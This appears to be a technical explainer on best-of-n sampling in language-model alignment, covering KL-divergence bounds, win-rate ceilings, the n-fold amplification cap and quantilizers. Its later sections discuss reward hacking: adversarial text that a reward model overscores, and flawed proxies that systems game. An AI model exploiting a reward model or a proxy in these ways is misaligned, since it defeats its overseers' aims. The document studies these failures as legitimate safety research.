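# Best-of-n sampling and what it shows about alignment already present in the base model

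## What best-of-n sampling is and why it bears on alignment

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without retraining it. An operator gives the model one prompt, draws n independent responses, scores each of them, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is usually a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques.

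Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, yet it performs comparably to much more elaborate tools. This is informative because selecting among a model's outputs cannot teach the model anything. If selection alone produces well-behaved output, the model must already have been able to produce it.

### Responses as draws from a distribution

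A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. A model given a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over complete responses, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as one. Two responses sampled from the same model and prompt will usually differ.

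Developers begin by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that same pretrained model, also names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

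Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. It keeps the same training objective but trains on example responses that people have written or chosen. For instance, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned pretrained models on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts.

### Scores from human comparisons

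Good example responses take a lot of work to write, and people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a typical comparison. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that reply.

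A reward model learns from thousands of such choices to give any response a single number. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the differences doesn't affect which response it picks.

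The choices are noisy. In the summarization project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data gives a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people really want. The gold reward is a score that represents that real aim.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

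Korbak and colleagues point out that if reward is the only objective, the best possible policy (a model's distribution over responses) puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model does not prevent it. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from a fixed starting point, called the reference model.

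The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the reference model. We can estimate it by drawing responses from the new distribution, dividing each one's probability under that distribution by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

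Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a two-outcome model that makes the calculation easy. Suppose a model can give only two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer always ranks the good one higher. Best-of-n returns the bad response only when all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 4 the probabilities become 15/16 and 1/16, so the KL divergence is

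(15/16) × ln(15/8) + (1/16) × ln(1/8) ≈ 0.589 − 0.130 = 0.459 nats.

The divergence in this model never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), however large n grows, because best-of-n sampling can at most double the probability of a good response, from 1/2 to 1.

KL-regularized RL puts the reward and the charge into one objective. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of response y to a given prompt and q(y) for the new model's. Training looks for the q that maximizes

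(average of r(y) over responses drawn from q) − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference but limits how far it can increase reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage collapse onto one kind of output and to keep the model's outputs similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence implies that the model largely retains the reference model's capabilities.

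This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as the starting point for a training method of their own:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To derive the formula, note that the KL term is an average over draws from q, so the whole objective is the average of r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)). Dividing by −β means we now minimize the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) − r(y)/β, which equals the average of ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. Dividing p(y) exp(r(y)/β) by Z gives a proper distribution, and the expression equals the KL divergence from q to that distribution, minus ln Z. Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so q must equal the formula above.

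Ideal KL-regularized RL multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If two responses differ in reward by β, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e, about 2.7. In the two-outcome model, with rewards of 1 and 0, setting β to about 0.37 gives the good response a probability of 15/16, the same as best-of-4.

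Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading, training a model and filtering its samples are two ways to approximate the posterior. The formula describes an ideal, and they note that a network may be unable to represent the target distribution exactly, in which case real training only gets near it.

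### Best-of-4 by hand

Suppose the prompt is "Which is further north, Rome or New York?" and we sample the four responses below from a model. The scores are one row from a worked example in Lambert's textbook, but the prompt, responses and probabilities are invented.

| Response | Score | Probability in a single draw | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude. | 0.7 | 10% | 34.4% |
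| Rome. | 0.5 | 30% | 52.7% |
| Which is further south, Paris or Madrid? | 0.3 | 20% | 10.4% |
| New York, since its winters are colder. | 0.2 | 40% | 2.6% |

In this run, best-of-4 returns the top row, which has the highest score, and discards the others. Another run might draw "Rome." twice and New York twice, in which case it would return "Rome."

The last column shows how often best-of-n would return each response over many runs, assuming the model can give only these four. It uses a rule from Beirami and colleagues, which assumes that no two responses tie. The best of n draws scores at or below some level only if every draw does. So the probability that best-of-n returns a given response is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that response, raised to the power n, minus the chance that one draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n. For "Rome." the two chances are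 0.9 and 0.6, so with n = 4 the probability is 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or about 0.527.

The wrong answer was the most likely single response, at 40%, but using a decent scorer to pick the best of four draws cut its probability to under 3%. The KL divergence of the last column from the one before it is about 0.58 nats. The most common output is now "Rome." rather than the top-scoring response, which turns up in only one draw in ten and so is often missing from a set of four.

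Best-of-4 changed how often each of the four responses comes out, but the model could already produce all of them. If the model had given zero probability to a fifth, perfect response with the coordinates of both cities, no number of draws would have found it. The RL formula has the same property, since zero times any factor is still zero. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice what matters is how much probability the good responses start with, which is called coverage. Someone drawing four samples will almost never see a response that has a one-in-a-million chance.

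OpenAI researchers have used "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. Lambert reserves the term for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the model's weights.

### Two different models called "base"

The reference model is the model that supplies the n samples or, in RL, the model that the KL penalty measures distance from. Its distribution over whole responses is the base distribution. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned after pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues distinguished the pretrained model, the supervised model, and the model they trained with RL, and their penalty measured distance from the supervised model. Liu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as the typical reference, and Lambert agrees, adding that an earlier RL checkpoint sometimes takes its place.

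Writers use "base model" in different senses, which can obscure which model an experiment started from. Lambert uses it for a pretrained model, as in the name Llama 3.1 405B Base. Beirami and colleagues write that raising n means drifting away from "the base model", by which they mean the reference model, whatever its training. The "base reference policy" in Rafailov and colleagues is the model after supervised fine-tuning. More theoretical writing often does start from the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues take it as the prior, and so does *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the risks of using predictive models, when it discusses their result. Someone who reads both the theory and the experiments can easily assume, mistakenly, that the experiments also started from a pretrained model.

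When best-of-n sampling selects good responses from a fine-tuned model, it shows that the fine-tuned model could produce them. It doesn't show whether the pretrained model could also produce them or whether the model learned to do so from the human-written examples.

### The question

According to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning but uses more computation per answer. In one project on answering questions with a web browser, the best of 64 samples beat the RL-trained model. Even in a sample this small, a response that a model gives once in thirty draws will probably appear.

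Lambert describes what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, the view that later training mostly amplifies valuable behaviour the pretrained model already has. He expects it to hold for light training recipes but fail for the compute-heavy ones that now produce the leading models. Best-of-n can help quantify disputes like this because the amount of selection is known exactly. If choosing among a few dozen samples works about as well as training, we can ask how much of the good behaviour existed before that training, and whether it was in the pretrained model or only in the fine-tuned model that supplied the samples.

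## How far best-of-n moves a model: the KL formula

Anyone who knows n can put a limit on how far best-of-n sampling has moved a model, without looking at the prompt, the model or the scorer. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

With 64 samples, the formula gives 3.17 nats. The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers treated it as exact for several years. It is very accurate for long free-form answers but far too high for short factual ones, and the overestimate makes best-of-n look worse than it is.

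### Deriving the formula

We can replace each response by its rank u, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score below it. A response with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's responses. We assume for now that scores vary continuously, so two draws never tie. The rank of a single draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer measures, because a tenth of all draws must land in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on.

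Now take n draws. The highest rank among them is below u only if all n ranks are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density of the highest rank:

n × u^(n−1)

A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For best-of-4 the ratio is 4u³, which equals 4 at the top, 1 at about u = 0.63, and 0.5 at the median. Best-of-4 therefore makes the top 37% of responses more likely and the rest less likely. Under best-of-n, no response becomes more than n times as likely as before.

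The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, taken over what best-of-n returns:

ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]

E[ln u] is the average of ln u when u is the highest of n ranks. It equals the integral of n × u^(n−1) × ln u from 0 to 1, which is −1/n, and this gives the formula. We can also get −1/n from waiting times. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln u has the same distribution as the wait, in minutes, for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The highest rank corresponds to the shortest wait. With n independent events of this kind, the first arrives after 1/n of a minute on average, so the average of ln u is −1/n.

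So far we have the divergence between two distributions over ranks, but we want the divergence over responses. With continuous scores and no ties, the two divergences are equal because each rank belongs to one response. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio directly for responses as n × F^(n−1), where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than the given response.

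Statisticians call the sorted values of a sample its order statistics. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) studied them using information theory in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*.

### How large the numbers are

| n | ln n | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

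The KL divergence for best-of-n is up to one nat below ln n, the value in the middle column and the one most people would guess first. That guess comes from treating best-of-n as taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which OpenAI's 2022 post describes as something like what it does. Sampling until a response landed in the top 1/n, a procedure Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, would make every surviving response exactly n times as likely, so the divergence would be ln n. Best-of-n diverges less because there is roughly a 37% chance that none of the n draws lands in the top 1/n, and it then returns a lower-ranked response.

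Exponentiating the nats gives a likelihood ratio. For best-of-64, e^3.17 is about 24, so a returned response is, in the geometric mean, about 24 times as likely as under the reference model. Spread over a response of 100 tokens, 3.17 nats is about 0.03 nats per token.

The divergence grows very slowly with n. Doubling n never adds more than 0.69 nats, and once n is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI regards this as the main limitation of best-of-n. In its summarization work, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

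An operator can get around the slow growth by selecting during writing instead of at the end. In blockwise best-of-n, the operator samples n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from it. This needs a scorer that can handle unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is then at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. For a 100-token response written in blocks of 20 with n = 4, the limit is 5 × 0.64, or 3.2 nats, which is about the same as for best-of-64 but with only four candidates at a time.

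### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumed continuous scores, but a language model produces strings of tokens, and each string has a definite probability. On the scale of ranks, a response is therefore a strip and not a point. It stretches from F⁻, the chance that one draw scores strictly lower, up to F, the chance that one draw scores no higher, and its width is the response's own probability. Best-of-n returns the response whenever the highest of the n ranks lands in its strip, so the exact probability is

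Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

This rule gives the last column of the Rome and New York table, and Beirami and colleagues use it to show that the formula overstates the divergence. In the continuous derivation, the ratio n × u^(n−1) rises from the left edge of each strip to the right edge. A real response has only one ratio, the average over its strip. KL divergence averages the function x ln x, which is convex, so replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the divergence. The total over all strips is therefore at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

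The two-outcome model from the previous section works like a coin flip, and its true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At n = 4 the formula gives 0.636 nats, a moderate overestimate of the true 0.459. At n = 64 the true value is almost 0.693, but the formula gives 3.17 and keeps growing without limit as n increases.

The formula also overestimates the divergence in the Rome and New York example, but it takes more samples for the error to become large. With four samples the true divergence is 0.58 nats and the formula gives 0.64, while with 64 samples the figures are 2.29 and 3.17. The true divergence cannot go much higher, because the reference model gives the best answer with 10% probability, and a model that always gives that answer has a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference model. In general, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the reference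 model's probability of the highest-scoring response.

The KL divergence can level off more than once. Another of the paper's constructed examples has five possible responses. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence climbs to about 1.4 nats (ln 4) as best-of-n settles on the second-best response. It stays near there until n is large enough for the best response to start appearing among the samples, then rises toward 9.2 nats. The formula gives a smooth logarithmic curve that misses these plateaus.

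Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound differently. The proof starts with n independent exponential waiting times, for which the divergence of the maximum from a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Scores are functions of these waiting times, and responses are functions of the scores. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence for responses is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Equality holds if no two responses share a score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

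This second proof also covers ties, which are common in practice but which Beirami and colleagues assumed don't occur. Suppose the scorer is a program that marks answers right or wrong, the model is right half the time, and the operator breaks ties at random. Even if every answer is a unique string with a tiny probability, the program gives only two scores, so the divergence is the same as for the coin. It never exceeds 0.693 nats, even with thousands of samples.

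### When the bound is tight

If no two responses share a score, the formula is accurate as long as the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the truth is at most

2n(n − 1) × (the chance that two independent draws are identical).

If no response to a prompt has a probability above one in a million, which is plausible for a paragraph of free text, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats at n = 64. At n = 1,000, where the formula gives 5.91 nats, the error is only guaranteed to be less than 2 nats.

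The guarantee is very loose, though. With 100 equally likely responses and n = 10, the theorem allows a gap of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's whole value of 1.40, but the actual gap is under 0.001. Beirami and colleagues summarize their results with a less strict rule of thumb, that the formula is good when n times the probability of the returned response is much less than 1. This rule is rough, because their proof needs the stronger condition that n² times the largest response probability is small. But it matches their calculations for uniform distributions, where the true divergence follows the formula until n approaches the number of possible responses and then flattens out.

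When the best response has probability ε and nε is much greater than 1, the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is close to ln(nε) − 1, which grows without limit as n increases.

Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using four prompts from a public instruction dataset. Two were open-ended, asking for the function of a computer motherboard and three tips for staying healthy. The other two were "What is the capital of France?" and a request to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question. For prompts like the one about France, where the model has few plausible answers, the formula's value was already well above the true KL divergence at about 20 samples.

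They describe these prompts as cherry-picked, and they scored each response by the model's own log-probability for it. This makes the most probable response the best one, which is about as unfavourable to the formula as a score can be. But they saw similar trends when they scored responses by brevity. The effect therefore seems real for this type of question, but we can't tell from four prompts how common it is across everything people ask.

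### Estimating the true divergence

The exact divergence requires every possible response and its score, which nobody has for a real prompt. Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate that needs only the probability ε of a single response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The first half of the expression treats all responses below the top one as continuous, and the second half treats the top response as a single outcome with probability ε. If ε is the probability of the best response the model could give, the expression is a proven upper bound on the divergence, and a tighter one than the formula. For the coin at n = 4, it gives 0.499, compared with the true divergence of 0.459 and the formula's 0.636.

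An operator who has drawn n samples does not know whether they include the best possible response. The practical version therefore uses the probability of the response that best-of-n returned, and averages the result over many runs. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate always lies between zero and the formula's value, but they only conjecture that its average is at least as large as the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases support the conjecture, but without a proof the estimate could in principle make best-of-n look closer to the reference model than it is. The estimate is also noisy when a high-scoring response is rare, because it then depends heavily on whether that response was drawn.

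This method needs the model's probability for a complete response, and many commercial interfaces return only text. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the problem by dividing the exact best-of-n probability by the response's original probability, F − F⁻. The quotient is a sum of n terms:

F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) × F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)

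An operator can estimate F and F⁻ by drawing extra samples and finding the fraction that score no higher than the response and the fraction that score lower. Schweisthal and colleagues use the ratio to predict from logged conversations how much best-of-n would improve the outcomes people care about. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an estimate with a full proof, but for a slightly different procedure called soft best-of-n. This procedure picks one of the n draws at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A larger β means stronger selection, and as β grows without limit the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. For each set of draws, the estimate is ln n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out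 these probabilities are, and it is zero when one draw is certain to win and ln k when the probability is split equally among k draws. The average of the estimate is never less than the true divergence.

In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, the bound becomes ln n minus the average of ln k, where k is the number of draws that tie for the highest score. Without ties it equals ln n, which for large n is almost one nat higher than the familiar formula. The bound is very tight when ties are common. For the coin with 64 samples, about 32 draws tie for first place, and the bound is 0.70 nats against a true value of 0.69. The familiar formula is also an upper bound, so one can use whichever is smaller.

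An experiment by Phan and colleagues also shows why the sample count alone is a poor measure of distance. They kept the probabilities of a model with eight possible outputs fixed and changed which outputs had high rewards. As the number of samples grew, soft best-of-n ended up fairly close to the starting distribution when the high rewards were on likely outputs, and much farther away when they were on rare ones. The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same value in all these cases. If best-of-64 has a true divergence far below 3.17 nats on some prompt, either the scorer gave many responses the same score or the reference model was already producing top-scoring responses fairly often.

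### The ceiling on win rates

Researchers usually also report the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the best-of-n response to a single draw from the reference model. If the judge uses the same score used to select the response, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, apply best-of-n to the first n, and compare its pick with the last one. Without ties, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the last one wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The rank argument gives the same answer. A response of rank u beats a fresh draw with probability u, and the average of u under the density n × u^(n−1) is n/(n + 1).

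The maximum win rate is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. It rises from 50% to 80% over the first 0.64 nats and increases very little after 3 nats.

Ties count as half a win and pull the win rate below the ceiling. In the coin model, even a policy that always gives the good response ties with its opponent half the time, so the win rate stops at 75%. Beirami and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two samples are identical. This bound grows with n rather than n², so the win-rate ceiling has a much stronger guarantee than the KL formula. With 1,000 samples and no response more likely than one in a million, the ceiling is off by at most 0.05 percentage points.

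These win rates are based on the scorer's ratings, not on human judgments. When Beirami and colleagues scored Gemma's responses by brevity, best-of-64 could win up to 98.5% of comparisons just by selecting shorter responses. People might not prefer those responses, and if a human judge disagreed with the scorer often enough, the win rate under that judge could fall below 50%.

### What this means for published comparisons

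In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote as an analytic value, without a derivation. They used it to assign 1.2 nats to their best-of-8 policy and 5.2 nats to best-of-512. In the 2022 OpenAI post, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao called it the exact answer and explained it with the top-1/n intuition. They required that the distribution supplying the samples have no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Language models always violate this condition, because every response they can produce has positive probability. Later papers mostly used the formula without stating the condition. Beirami and colleagues list several, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

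Papers of this kind plot reward or win rate against KL divergence on the horizontal axis, with one curve per method. A method is better if it scores higher at the same divergence. The formula places each best-of-n point too far to the right, but this error doesn't affect the point's height, which comes from actual samples. The true curve is therefore at least as good as the published one. In the coin model, best-of-64 reaches its 75% win rate at 0.69 nats, but a plot based on the formula would put it at 3.17 nats. A comparison that uses the upper bound for best-of-n and a measured divergence for the other method is biased against best-of-n.

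The bias is probably small for most published curves. Sampled summaries and long answers are rarely identical, and a neural reward model rarely gives two of them the same score, so the formula should be nearly exact at the values of n people use. The bias would matter much more for short answers, multiple-choice questions and pass/fail scoring.

The formula also measures distance only from the distribution that supplied the samples. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-n samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's likely tokens even more likely. Their 5.2 nats is therefore an upper bound on the distance from this sharpened version of the supervised model. The distance from the same model at its ordinary temperature of 1 also depends on the sharpening, which the formula doesn't account for, and could well be larger than 5.2 nats.

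## The limit on how much any single behaviour can be amplified

Best-of-n sampling can make a behaviour at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. A behaviour here means any set of responses, such as all those that flatter the user or all those that contain a working recipe for a poison. This cap is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence alone. Best-of-64 diverges from the reference model by at most 3.17 nats, but a different policy within that limit could make a one-in-a-million behaviour hundreds of thousands of times more common.

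### The proof

Suppose a single draw from the reference model shows the behaviour with probability p. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can show the behaviour only if at least one draw does, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

probability under best-of-n ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p.

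This argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the cap holds even if the scorer is inaccurate, is adversarial, or gives many responses the same score. Best-of-n reaches the first limit only when the scorer ranks the behaviour above everything else the model might write.

Most behaviours end up far below the cap. According to the ratio n × u^(n−1) from the KL derivation, a rare behaviour becomes more common under best-of-64 only if it scores in about the top 6% of the model's responses. If it scores at the median, it practically disappears.

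The limit also applies to averages. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the money a reader loses because of response y. Since best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, the average cost is at most n times the base model's average. This holds even if the cost function is unknown.

### What a KL budget allows

Now suppose we know only that a policy lies within 3.17 nats of the reference model. To raise a behaviour's probability from p to a at the lowest possible KL divergence, the policy should scale up all responses that show the behaviour by one factor and scale down all the others by another. The divergence is then

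a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million and a at 0.27, this comes to

0.27 × ln(270,000) + 0.73 × ln(0.73) ≈ 3.38 − 0.23 = 3.15 nats.

A policy within the budget could show the behaviour 27% of the time, while best-of-64 can show it at most 64 times in a million, about 4,200 times less often.

The gap is this large because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making something 270,000 times as likely costs only 12.5 nats on the occasions when it happens, and the policy behaves normally the rest of the time. The cap limits the largest ratio instead of the average one. Mroueh connects the two through the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α that includes KL divergence at α = 1 and gives more weight to large ratios as α rises. For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most

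ln(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1).

At n = 64, this bound is 3.17 nats for KL divergence and 3.47 nats for α = 2. As α goes to infinity, the bound approaches ln 64, or 4.16 nats, which is the logarithm of the n-fold cap.

A policy can stay within a modest KL limit and still produce extremely improbable text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They calculate that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model. By the same formula, a policy with a divergence of 3.17 nats could produce it about once in 420 responses. Best-of-n would not return it at any feasible n.

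Kwa and colleagues also prove a more general result about heavy-tailed rewards, meaning rewards whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. For any such distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one in a trillion responses has a reward above a million. A policy that produced such responses once in 10,000 times would raise the average reward by at least 100 points with a KL divergence under 0.002 nats. Best-of-2 can have a KL divergence of up to 0.19 nats, about a hundred times as much, but would at most double the one-in-a-trillion chance.

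These results show that such policies exist, but a KL-penalized training run might not find them. LawrenceC, in a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), gives an example where even the ideal solution goes wrong. A model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries, and best-of-100 has the same risk. Under KL-regularized RL, the adversarial sentence makes up at least half of the output unless β is above roughly 7,200. But with β that high, the best ordinary sentence becomes only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training achieves almost nothing.

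LawrenceC notes that clipping the reward would remove the problem. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the ideal RL policy makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely. Clipping scores at 100 and setting β to 25 would limit amplification to about 55-fold. Best-of-n doesn't need clipping because its cap doesn't depend on the scores.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at the same kind of limit while working on a different problem, how to stop a powerful AI system from pursuing a badly specified goal too hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction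 q.

Taylor gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A pure maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected profit, however strange. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of ordinary trades. Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large, or 10 times in this example.

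Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. Because the unknown cost might fall entirely on one action, such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Within that limit, expected utility is highest when the best action gets as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is the same as sampling from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by utility.

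Best-of-n satisfies the same cost limit with q = 1/n, but it is slightly worse than optimal. On average, a best-of-64 pick outranks 98.5% of the reference model's responses, compared with 99.2% for a 1/64-quantilizer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler way to get nearly the same result from a language model.

All of this assumes that the base distribution is acceptably safe. If one in a thousand actions from the base distribution leads to disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer's actions could lead to disaster 10% of the time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If large harms and large benefits roughly cancel in the base distribution, a quantilizer might multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

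A base distribution can also be less safe than the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an idealized model that learns by Bayesian inference to predict what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. They prove that an agent can then get close to the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence, and that more training data helps extremely slowly. The n-fold cap still applies, but to the imitator's probability rather than the people's. If people would never do something and the imitator gives it a 0.1% chance, best-of-64 could do it 6% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they say this can't currently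 be tested in practice.

The optimality theorem also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and an unknown remainder. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the proxy can understate the true reward only by a limited amount but can overstate it by any amount. If only the overstatement is limited, either plain imitation or plain maximization gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

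Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. One proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right when the aim was to finish quickly, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third task was a pinball game in which a player can pile up points by trapping the ball. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and on all three tasks they beat systems trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better only for the robot, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. One likely reason for the weak pinball result is the small amount of data, since the top 1% of 380 recorded games is about four games.

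### Thresholding

If we know the score that marks the top fraction q of a language model's responses to a prompt, we can easily build a quantilizer by sampling responses until one reaches that score, a procedure called rewind-and-repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if a single draw passes with probability w, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average, the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/w), and the win rate against the base model, measured by the same scorer, is 1 − w/2.

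The table compares best-of-64 with two thresholds, assuming continuous scores with no ties.

| | Best-of-64 | Threshold at the top 1/64 | Threshold with the same KL as best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.17 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| Win rate by the scorer | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Draws per answer | 64 | 64 on average | 24 on average |
| Largest amplification | 64-fold | 64-fold | 24-fold |

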